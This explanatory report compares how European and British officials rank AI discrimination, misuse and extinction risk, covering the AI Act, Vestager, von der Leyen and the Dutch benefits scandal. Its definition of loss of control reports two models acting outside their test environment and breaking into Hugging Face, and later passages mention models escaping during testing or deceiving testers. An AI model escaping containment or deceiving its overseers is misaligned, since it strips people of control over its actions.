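# How European regulators rank AI discrimination, criminal and police misuse, and extinction risk

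## The three kinds of harm and the officials who rank them

Since 2023, senior officials in the European Union and the United Kingdom have argued in public about which harms from artificial intelligence governments should deal with first. They have argued mostly about unfair treatment by automated decisions, misuse of AI by criminals or the police, and possible disasters caused by very capable systems, up to and including human extinction. Officials have ranked these harms differently and for different reasons, and some have changed their minds. Many of the same people propose laws, divide budgets and choose which companies to investigate. But the harms an official calls urgent in a speech are often not the ones the law covers first or the ones her staff spend most of their time on.

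### What the harms are

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system treats people worse because of a protected trait, such as sex or ethnicity, or because of something that stands in for that trait, such as a postcode. A bank's lending software may never receive an applicant's ethnicity and still turn down more people from one ethnic group, because it marks down the districts where they live. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says AI needs rules partly because people often cannot find out why a system reached its result, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or benefit claimant lost out unfairly.

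Misuse of AI can be by criminals or by the police, and the two have little in common. Criminal misuse is the use of AI by offenders, for example for fraud, hacking or sexual abuse images, as when someone clones a daughter's voice to get money out of her father. Police misuse is the use of AI by police or other authorities in ways that violate rights, such as running every face at a peaceful demonstration through a recognition system. An official who worries about "AI and policing" may therefore mean that fraudsters will adopt the tools faster than detectives can respond, or that detectives will use the tools on people who have done nothing wrong. The first worry is an argument for giving the police more AI, and the second for giving them less.

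The drafters of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, had to face both worries in a single article. Police who want to use live facial recognition in a public place must consider how serious, probable and widespread the harm would be if they did not use it, and then ask the same about the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned. (The wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it now stands.)

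The remaining terms concern disasters. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes very large harm short of extinction, such as a million deaths from a pathogen that a terrorist group made with a model's help. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans, for instance because systems far more capable than people pursue a goal incompatible with human survival and nobody can stop them.

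Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term describes how a harm comes about, whatever its size. A company can lose control of a system for an afternoon and suffer only a stolen password, while terrorists can cause a catastrophe with a model that does exactly what they tell it. In a limited real example, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident appears in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai on the start of European enforcement.

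### Who decides what

In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, amend and adopt them. The Commission proposed the latest change to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, Parliament voted on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the amendments entered into force on 27 July. A commissioner with strong views about which harm comes first can shape a proposal but needs the other two institutions to make it law.

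The Commission also supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, through its AI Office. The Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the office is not an independent agency. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

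National authorities enforce most of the rest. In Germany the Federal Network Agency is the central supervisor, but the financial regulator BaFin oversees AI in banking and insurance, according to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). BaFin, not the AI Office, therefore supervises a German bank's lending software. Many countries have been slow to set up national enforcement. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their single contact point for market surveillance, though the deadline was 2 August 2025; 高 takes the count from a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. When the AI Board, where member states coordinate, met on 18 November 2026, its members were still exchanging experiences of appointing these authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

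Member states alone are responsible for national security, and the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, so its own ministers and Parliament set the rules for its police forces and public bodies. A British company that sells an AI system in the EU must still comply with the AI Act, because the Act covers providers wherever they are based.

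### The AI Act in outline

The Act has four main parts. The first bans nine practices, including social scoring, predicting from a profile alone that a person will commit a crime, and live facial recognition by police in public places, though police may use the last for purposes such as finding missing people and responding to imminent terrorist threats. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. The second part covers high-risk systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive areas such as credit, hiring, benefits or policing. These remain legal, but their providers will have to assess risks, use data good enough to limit discriminatory results, log what the system does and arrange for human oversight. Those duties start on 2 December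 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. The third part sets transparency duties, which have applied since August 2026. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The fourth part covers general-purpose models. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), their providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to such models. A separate code of practice gives the details of this duty.

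### Grounds for ranking

Officials who rank one harm above another may be judging how likely the harms are, how severe they are, how soon they will occur, how good the evidence for them is, how much regulation can reduce them, or whether their own institution has the legal power to act. They rarely say which of these criteria they are using.

Two of the grounds appear in the Act's definition of risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The Act gives no formula for combining them. Multiplication is the obvious candidate, but it needs a common unit of harm, and there is no agreed unit that covers both refused mortgages and deaths.

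artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* contains the nearest thing to an official ranking procedure. It allows the Commission to add a use of AI to the high-risk list if the use falls within an area already on the list and its risk equals or exceeds that of the uses already there. The criteria, which Algolia reproduces from a draft, include how widely people use the system, how autonomously it acts, whether a human can override it, and how much harm its use has already caused. The criterion of past harm gives much more weight to discrimination, such as biased lending, than to extinction, which cannot have a record of earlier cases. But the Commission cannot use Article 7 to compare biased hiring with loss of control, because it may only compare uses within the listed areas. According to a 2026 review document from the Council of the EU, the AI Office is supposed to develop an "objective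 and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels. That work also serves the review of the Act's existing lists.

Present harms leave evidence, so an official who insists on good evidence will tend to rank them above future ones, even without deciding that future harms matter less. But legislation is slow. The AI Act's main duties on high-risk systems begin in December 2027, more than three years after the Act entered into force in August 2024. At that pace, if officials wait for solid evidence of a harm expected in three years, the rules will take effect after the harm has begun.

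Agreeing on all the facts would not make officials agree on the order. Suppose two officials, Anna and Ben, accept the same invented numbers for the next ten years. Hiring software will wrongly reject a million applicants in the EU, and good rules would halve that, sparing 500,000 people a wrongful rejection. There is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, and good rules would cut that chance by a tenth, saving 100 lives on average (a million deaths, times one in a thousand, times a tenth).

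Anna puts hiring first. She says the hiring rules give half a million actual people a fair chance at a job, while in 999 futures out of 1,000 the attack never comes and the other rules save nobody. Ben puts the attack first. On these numbers, choosing hiring means giving up one life to prevent 5,000 wrongful rejections, and he would not make that trade. Neither has made a factual mistake, and further study of hiring software or pathogens would not resolve their disagreement.

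About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, even leaving out the generations who would never be born. This could be a reason to take tiny probabilities seriously, or to distrust the multiplication, especially when nobody can show whether the true chance is nearer one in a million or one in ten.

### Rankings in speeches, in law and in enforcement

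Officials' spoken rankings are the easiest to find and commit them to the least. In a 2023 BBC interview, *Discrimination bigger concern from AI than human extinction, says EU*, Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, put discrimination ahead of extinction, but her statement did not require companies to change anything.

A ranking in law has to be inferred from what legislators banned, how large they made the fines and when they made the duties start, and these don't always agree. Banned practices carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for providers of general-purpose models. By that measure, crime prediction from profiles ranks above any mistake a provider might make in assessing systemic risk. By start date, the duties on general-purpose models come more than two years before those on hiring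 and credit software, which looks like the reverse of Vestager's order. But the dates are weak evidence of what legislators thought worse, because they attributed the later start for high-risk systems to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Older legislation also gives some protection against discrimination in the meantime, though the Commission considers it insufficient for AI.

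The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 2 December, the day the ninth ban began to apply, the Commission sent questions about "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported. The high-risk duties on hiring software did not yet apply, and national authorities will do most of the work of enforcing them, so the order of these enforcement steps is not evidence that the Commission cares little about biased hiring.

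### The two texts of 2023

European officials started ranking extinction against discrimination in response to two public appeals. Commentators have tended to treat the appeals as one, although they differ a good deal.

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. It also called for new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, and the count on the institute's site later reached 31,810. Early lists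 were unreliable because people had added false names before the launch, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that some genuine signatories did not agree with every word. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who now chairs the Scientific Panel that advises on the AI Act, was a genuine signatory.

The body of the letter does not contain the word "extinction". Its questions are about propaganda, the automation of jobs, machine minds that might replace humans, and "loss of control of our civilization", in that order.

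The extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023, published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble, in Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement is meant to make this easier. Bengio and Russell signed again. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

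None of those three chief executives is among the prominent signatories of the pause letter. They presumably found the May sentence easier to sign because it committed them to nothing, whereas the March letter would have had them stop work. The May sentence gives no probability, date or policy. It compares extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war, not with discrimination, and the Center's press release called it "crucial" to address the harms that AI was already causing. An official who replied that discrimination mattered more was therefore rejecting a claim that the signatories had not explicitly made. But a "global priority" competes with other priorities for an official's time, and the European Parliament was due to vote on its version of the AI Act two weeks later.

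## Vestager in 2023: discrimination before extinction

The BBC published its interview with Margrethe Vestager two weeks after the extinction statement, on the eve of Parliament's vote of 14 June 2023. Vestager, a Danish politician, ran digital policy and competition at the Commission, which had proposed the AI Act. For two years people had been asking her why she wanted to regulate AI at all, since they thought rules would only hold back innovation. Now some of the best-known AI researchers were warning of human extinction, which made the proposal look too weak.

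### What she told the BBC

Vestager said the risk of extinction "may exist, but I think the likelihood is quite small". She thought it more likely that AI would discriminate against people, who would "not be seen as who they are". Her examples were a bank using AI to decide whether she could get a mortgage and municipal social services using it on residents. Neither, she said, should treat anyone worse because of gender, colour or postal code. Daily Friend's *EU official dismisses threat of AI* (2023) reproduced these words, but its headline goes well beyond them, since she said the risk may exist.

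The remark about being seen "as who they are" suggests she was concerned about more than inaccurate software. A bank's system can correctly predict the default rate in a poor district and still refuse a loan to a woman there who would have repaid it. Better prediction would make such cases rarer, but the bank would still be judging her by her neighbours.

She had other worries as well. According to The Thaiger's *AI discrimination more pressing than human extinction, says EU competition chief*, she warned that people could use AI to influence elections and that police and intelligence services would struggle to keep ahead of criminals in adopting it. (She wanted strict limits on live facial recognition by the police, with exceptions for cases such as a missing child or a fleeing terrorist.)

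Vestager said of the pause letter that nobody could enforce a pause. That seems right, at least for the Commission, which had no inspectors in California or Beijing. A worldwide pause needs every serious laboratory to stop and somebody to check that they have, and a laboratory that carried on in secret would gain six months on its rivals.

Vestager was nearly as sceptical about quick global agreement. Global Government Forum's *AI could deny vulnerable citizens public services, fears EU chief* reported her view that AI regulation had to be a "global affair", but that people should not expect a United Nations approach soon. In the meantime, she said, "we should do what we can here and now". She wanted to start with like-minded countries before bringing in China, and to agree a voluntary code of conduct with the United States while the AI Act went through its remaining stages. She preferred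 getting "80% now" to holding out for everything and never getting it.

Her ranking was close to the common view in Parliament that week, when members debated the bill on 13 June (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). Brando Benifei, one of the two members steering the bill, opened by noting that alarms about extinction often came from the big technology companies themselves, and said Europe had been working on existing risks rather than futuristic ones. Even his case for new rules on systems like ChatGPT rested partly on discrimination. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said the idea was not to take a pause. Barry Andrews, an Irish member, raised Geoffrey Hinton's warning of an existential threat, but like Vestager, he asked for a law about uses of the technology rather than the technology itself.

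Vestager did not mention extinction in the Commission's opening or closing remarks. She talked about trust, enforcement, and people's wish to live without being watched while knowing that "if the worst things happen, the police can do their job". The next day Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

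### From "unlikely" to "less pressing"

Her argument in the interview can be laid out like this:

1. AI might cause human extinction, but the likelihood is quite small.
2. AI is already leading to discrimination, or is very likely to.
3. So discrimination is the more pressing problem.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the more likely of two harms is more pressing, and that is false as a general rule. A family is much more likely to have a bicycle stolen than to lose its house in a fire, but sensible families insure the house first. Likelihood alone determines which harm is more pressing only when the two are roughly the same size.

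Some invented numbers illustrate the gap. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills all of them in the next ten years, the expected loss would be 450,000 deaths. Suppose also that AI systems wrongly refuse two million people a mortgage or a benefit over the same period. The table varies only the chance of extinction.

| Chance of extinction (invented) | Expected deaths in the EU | Wrongful refusals for each expected death |
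|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 450,000 | about 4 |
| 1 in 1 million | 450 | about 4,400 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.45 | about 4.4 million |

Hardly anyone thinks four refused mortgages are worse than a death. If there were 4.4 million refusals for each expected death, most people would probably deal with the refusals first. Reasonable people will disagree about some of the ratios in between. But people would ordinarily call all three chances "quite small", so the phrase cannot support her conclusion without some idea of how small.

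There are at least three things to say in Vestager's defence, and they are not equally good.

First, the numbers in the left-hand column have no firm basis. A supervisor can count how often a bank's software turns down women, but any figure for extinction risk depends on a chain of guesses about whether companies will build systems far more capable than people, what those systems will do, and whether anyone will be able to stop them. An error in any of these guesses carries through to the result.

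Multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss also makes it too easy to win arguments, because an official who accepts this method will favour whoever claims the largest stakes. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes the claim that a chance of human extinction or subjugation "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". It also describes an optimistic counterpart, in which well-behaved superintelligent systems solve humanity's other problems, for example by making fusion power commercially viable. Someone who believes in that benefit can multiply it by a small probability too, and conclude that Europe should hurry to develop such systems.

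But if nobody has a basis for putting the risk of extinction at 1 in 1,000, Vestager has no basis for her own premise that it is "quite small". The objection does support putting the better-documented harm first, which an official can do without saying that extinction is unlikely.

Vestager's defenders can also separate urgency from importance. When the tax office wrongly refuses a mother a benefit, she still has to pay that month's rent, and every week without a remedy adds more people like her. If "pressing" only means that action is needed soonest, Vestager could put discrimination first and still believe that extinction would be incomparably worse. Whether she would be right to put discrimination first depends on how soon the larger danger might arrive and how long it takes to prepare for it.

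The best defence of Vestager's ranking concerns the available remedies. As with Anna and Ben's invented numbers, what matters is how much harm the rules would prevent, however large the danger. In June 2023 the most prominent concrete proposal for reducing extinction risk was the six-month pause, which she thought unenforceable. Regulators could already try to reduce discrimination by forbidding the use of certain data, comparing a system's results for different groups, and giving people a right to appeal to a human being. Her remark about the pause therefore supports her ranking better than her remark about probability does.

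Even so, the pause letter had also asked for audits, liability rules and public money for safety research, all of which the EU could provide. An official who ranks a danger last because nobody knows how to address it will not fund the research that might lead to a remedy.

Her preference for "80% now" has a similar weakness. A certain 80% is better than a gamble on the whole unless the gamble has a better than 80% chance of success, which it never does in international negotiations. But the comparison assumes that the missing 20% is much like the rest and that legislators can add it later. If the missing 20% includes the rules against the worst outcome, the law is much less than 80% complete.

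### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The strongest evidence for Vestager's second premise came from the Netherlands, where the tax office had wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud. The case closely matches her social services example but does not support her mortgage example, which needs evidence from banks.

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, a state contribution towards the cost of nurseries and childminders. The benefits department of the tax office pays it, checks claims and recovers overpayments. Under the rules, the department pays an advance within eight weeks, before it can check the claim, and it usually checks long afterwards. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains the system in its July 2020 investigation report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

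Paying benefits before checking claims helps parents, but it also makes fraud easier. One gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, opened bank accounts, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had been pressing the department to focus on fraud since 2011, and the "Bulgarian fraud" added to the pressure. In 2013 the tax office set up a team to find organised abuse.

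The department also used a risk-classification model, software that picked out applications for staff to examine. Its developers gave it a set of indicators and weighted each one using examples of correct and incorrect applications. From March 2016 or earlier until October 2018, one indicator used the applicant's nationality.

Suppose a model using such an indicator screens applications from 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 foreign families, and 5% of the applications in each group contain a mistake. The model sends 400 Dutch and 1,200 foreign applications to staff for checking. If the mistakes are spread evenly, staff find 20 among the Dutch families and 60 among the foreign ones. Three times as many foreign families are then in trouble, even though both groups made mistakes at the same rate. If developers use those 80 cases to update the model without allowing for how the applications were selected,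 foreigners will appear to make more mistakes.

#### What the authority found

The authority found that the department had broken data protection law in three ways. It had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need. It had used nationality in the risk model, although a less intrusive method was available. It had also used nationality to search for organised fraud when it did not need to. The authority judged the last two uses discriminatory too, because distinguishing people by nationality was disproportionate to the purpose.

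Press accounts tend to conflate these findings. Thompson (2024), for example, writes in *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* that the government used an algorithm to flag people with dual nationality and a "foreign-sounding name". The authority's summary lists dual nationality among the records that the department should not have kept, and describes the model's indicator only as using the applicant's nationality. Dual nationality did matter in the search for organised fraud, but government auditors found that employees had looked it up themselves.

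Aleid Wolfsen, the authority's chairman, said in a statement that "the whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner" (Associated Press, 2020).

In November 2021 the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million. It first set the fine for each of the three violations at the top of one penalty band, then raised two of the fines to the top of the next band because those violations involved discrimination. It also counted the department's lack of cooperation against it. After a tip in April 2017, the authority had asked about second nationalities, and the tax office replied in July that it had no such data on Dutch claimants. In April 2019 the head of the department admitted that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. In *Dutch government to pay million Euro fine over racist data discrimination*, *netzpolitik.org* wrote that this was probably the first time a government had to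 pay for data-based discrimination against citizens.

#### How many families

Figures for the scandal vary widely because they cover different groups. The 583,000 households are everyone who received the benefit. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), the tax office still had more than 1.4 million people registered with a dual nationality in May 2018, but most people in a register never face a fraud investigation. Officials wrongly treated far fewer parents as cheats. Thompson and EUobserver both put the number in the thousands, and some of those parents had to repay thousands of euros each.

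The tax office also used a "black list" of 270,000 people to detect fraud. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reported that the data protection authority imposed a separate €3.7 million fine for the list in April 2022, and that Wolfsen said officials had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters for more than six years, "with dire consequences". The list was a different violation from the risk model, so adding its 270,000 names to the number of parents in the childcare scandal would produce a meaningless total.

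#### The algorithm, the law and the officials

EUobserver overstated the software's role when it wrote that artificial intelligence had "already brought down one government in Europe". The model selected which applications staff would review, but it did not issue demands for money.

The law contributed heavily to what happened next. The department paid first and checked later, so a family that failed a check lost future payments and also owed the state money it had already paid to a nursery.

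Officials then made matters worse. In 2017 the national ombudsman found that the department had been disproportionately harsh, and a later advisory committee concluded that it had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and overstepped them. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, noted that the committee also spoke of institutional bias. *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (DutchNews.nl, 2021) reported accusations of discrimination against the Council of State.

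Broadly, the model influenced which families got into trouble, while the law and the officials determined how harshly they were treated. Without the nationality indicator, the department would have checked a different mix of families and still treated some of them harshly. If the officials had been fair and the repayment rules lenient, the indicator would still have been discriminatory, but most families would have faced only an unfair extra check and some paperwork. The model was also not the only source of discrimination in choosing families, since employees could discriminate without any software by looking up nationalities by hand.

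#### What the government did

The department stopped using the model in July 2020. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, as Clifford Chance's *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine* (2022) recounts. Mark Rutte remained prime minister. When the authority announced its fine that December, the responsible state secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, accepted it and apologised again to the parents. Her letter to the lower house of parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), also sets out the reforms. The department no longer processed second nationalities. It had tested a replacement for the model on 500 housing benefit applications. The replacement used no variable weights and no thresholds derived from past examples. A new inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs was to start work on 1 January 2022.

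The reaction at EU level was mild. In October 2022 the Commission told members of the European Parliament that it understood the racial profiling had stopped and that the Netherlands was paying compensation, and it promised to keep watching, according to the Parliament's debate record (2022). The wider problem has continued since the scandal. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

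The Dutch case complicates the claim that regulators know the remedies for discrimination. The tax office broke data protection rules that were years older than the AI Act, and the authority could already penalise it under them. But four and a half years passed between the first tip and the fine, partly because the tax office gave a false answer about its own records. By then the department had already abandoned the model. An extra ban would have been of little use to the parents, but an inspector who could look inside the system in 2016 might have helped them a great deal. The AI Act's duties to keep logs and assess risks are closer to that kind of inspection.

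### The atomic bomb and the mortgage

In 2024 Vestager kept her examples but changed her argument. Her March essay *How to Think About AI Policy* (2024) returned to the mortgage, describing a loan as a way to put a roof over someone's head and let her build wealth. She added employers who use emotion-recognition software in recruitment, and doctors who use AI to find illnesses in brain images, "literally a matter of life or death". She wrote that one of the "most daunting" risks was that people may no longer be able to tell what is fake. She cited fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift that reached 47 million views on X before the platform suspended the user who had shared them. Deepfakes on a larger scale, such as during an election, "could threaten entire populations", she wrote.

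The essay does not mention extinction, and its central principle leaves little room for it. Vestager wrote that the Act regulates uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She compared facial recognition that helps disabled children in Poznań to communicate with facial recognition that lets officials in Beijing follow people through the streets. This approach works better for discrimination, which happens when somebody uses a system to decide about somebody else, than for loss of control. A model could escape during testing, before any bank or employer has put it to use, and a regulator who waits for that use would act too late.

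A month later, on 9 April 2024, Vestager lectured at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Robert Oppenheimer had directed after leading the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Her theme was a line from the film about him, "this is not a new weapon, it is a new world". In *Speech by Executive Vice President Vestager on technology and politics* (Vestager, 2024), she said that general-purpose AI was "challenging humanity" and raised the alignment problem, the question of how to make AI do what people want. She described it as steering a technology that has the power "to both serve and destroy us".

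Vestager said that whether AI brings existential risks to humanity was "certainly a debate worth having", but that it should not distract from the risks people experience today, which "are also existential" to those affected. Her examples included the "existential decisions" of whether someone can get a mortgage, go to university or receive the right medical treatment. She also counted predictive policing among these risks, along with the mass surveillance and social credit systems of authoritarian states.

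In the debate about humanity, "existential" refers to whether people will go on existing, while in Vestager's list it mostly means that a decision can shape the course of someone's life. A refused mortgage may be existential in her sense, but the applicant survives and can try another bank. A biased medical system that overlooks a tumour can kill a patient, but using the same word for that harm and for human extinction does not make them comparable in size.

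In 2023 Vestager had put discrimination before extinction because she considered it the likelier harm. In an interview after the lecture, Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer*, she added that dealing with "individual existential threats first" would give people "a much better go" at the threats to humanity.

Vestager mentioned the EU's AI Office, the American and British safety institutes and the need for more red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A regulator that has learned to demand documents from companies and hire people who understand them can use those skills on more than one kind of harm. But an inspector who compares loan approvals for men and women learns very little about whether a model would deceive the people testing it. Practice also takes time, which is a problem unless the larger danger is decades away.

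Her nuclear comparison supports ranking the threat to humanity much higher than she did. She told Axios that the moment resembled 1955, when the world was preparing to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (it followed in 1957). In the lecture she said that nuclear weapons had made international cooperation necessary because the consequences of failing to cooperate were "too big for anyone to contemplate". This is an argument from severity, and governments negotiated about nuclear war before they had mastered the smaller hazards of radiation. She also admitted that Europe had probably responded too late to the harms of online platforms. She said it had acted early on AI to avoid repeating that mistake, and acting early means acting before all the evidence is in.

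Vestager's ranking stayed the same from the BBC interview to Princeton, with present harms to individuals ahead of human extinction. But she began to take extinction more seriously, moving from considering it quite unlikely in June 2023 to treating it in April 2024 as worth debating and as a reason to seek global rules that would include governments "we fundamentally disagree with". Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had meanwhile put the extinction warning into her annual address. That may have made it awkward for Vestager, a vice-president, to keep playing the risk down, though she did not say whether it had influenced her.

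By the autumn she was leaving office and had mostly moved on to economics. In Ottawa she spoke about keeping the technology giants from blocking competition in AI, according to Hemmadi (2024), in *Margrethe Vestager on the future of AI*. She told MLex that Europe should embrace AI without giving up its standards on safety and privacy. In *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, given on 30 September, Vestager (2024) called everything about AI exciting and "a little bit scary", then discussed a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu on how much AI would raise productivity.

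## Von der Leyen in 2023: the extinction warning in the State of the Union address

Ursula von der Leyen read out the extinction statement to the European Parliament in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023, three months after Vestager's BBC interview. The Commission's president gives this address every September to review the Commission's work and announce new plans. With European elections due the following June, she had many subjects to cover, including Ukraine, farming, the price of gas and a new investigation into Chinese electric cars, and she spent only a few minutes on AI.

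### The warning and the measures

According to the official text, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023), von der Leyen started with the benefits of AI for healthcare, productivity and the climate. She then said that "we also should not underestimate the very real threats" and quoted the extinction statement's single sentence in full. She added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

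Von der Leyen spoke of threats in the plural, but extinction was the only danger from AI that she described. She did not mention mortgages, benefits or biased hiring. She mentioned disinformation and loss of privacy as problems of the internet, before she turned to AI. Someone who heard only this passage might have concluded that extinction was the Commission's main worry about AI.

Her proposals don't fit that impression. She grouped them under guardrails, governance and "guiding innovation". For guardrails, she asked Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. For governance, she wanted a global panel on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. To guide innovation, she announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to start-ups to train AI models. She also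 wanted companies to commit to the Act's principles before it came into force.

Von der Leyen's main guardrail was the AI Act, which, as the Commission proposed it in 2021, mostly covered uses such as hiring and credit. It therefore dealt with the harms on Vestager's list. The duties on the most capable models came in during the negotiations. A global panel could reduce the uncertainty about extinction, but only after some years of work. Giving start-ups supercomputer time does nothing to prevent extinction and in principle slightly raises the risk, because more companies can then train models, though a start-up sharing a public machine was unlikely to overtake OpenAI. She did not propose a limit on the most capable models, compulsory inspections of the laboratories that build them, or public money for safety research.

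Von der Leyen quoted the warning without ranking extinction risk first. The warning calls for making it "a" global priority, which a politician can support while putting several other things ahead of it. She used "number one priority" only for ensuring that AI develops in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way". That phrase is broad enough to cover almost any harm from AI, whether a system kills everyone or denies loans to people in certain postcodes.

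But her endorsement of the warning did matter. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, lists her speech alongside the White House and 10 Downing Street among the surprising places where the question of extinction had come up. Not all reporters treated the warning as the main news. The Italian agency ANSA led with the global panel and mentioned the warning later. Digital Watch's *European Commission president says Europe should lead efforts towards AI global framework* summarised all three groups of proposals but did not mention extinction.

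### Two leaders of one Commission

Vestager and von der Leyen did not strictly contradict each other, because a threat can be real and also quite unlikely. But Vestager mentioned extinction to put discrimination ahead of it, while von der Leyen warned of extinction without mentioning discrimination.

Vestager gave her own estimate of the likelihood of extinction, without saying where it came from. Von der Leyen gave no estimate and relied on the word of "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". That is reasonable for a politician who cannot check the matter herself, but the experts' statement gave no probability or date, so it was no guide to how much money or time the danger deserved.

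In practice, Vestager and von der Leyen wanted much the same things: the AI Act soon, voluntary commitments from companies in the meantime, and work with partner countries on wider rules. Vestager had warned people not to expect a United Nations approach soon, whereas von der Leyen asked for a global panel. But governments accept a panel that writes reports much more readily than a treaty that binds them.

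Von der Leyen's remark in the address about the speed of development is one possible explanation for the change of emphasis. The different jobs she and Vestager were doing may also have played a part. Vestager was defending a bill about uses of AI on the eve of a vote. Von der Leyen was claiming a leading role for Europe in global talks, and a danger to all humans is a better opening for such talks than how a municipal benefits office uses AI.

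### The distraction objection

The Italian political philosopher Daniela Tafani reposted the AI passage to a mailing list under the heading *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, and called it a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer the officials who are supposed to control them. The address gives the charge some support, since von der Leyen wanted technology companies to sit on the global panel along with the scientists. But she also used the warning to press for quick passage of a binding law on those same companies, which would be an odd result of capture unless the law was going to be weak.

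The charge reflects a more general objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. In a June 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, the editors of the journal *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* recounts that a British House of Lords committee found the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule catastrophe out.

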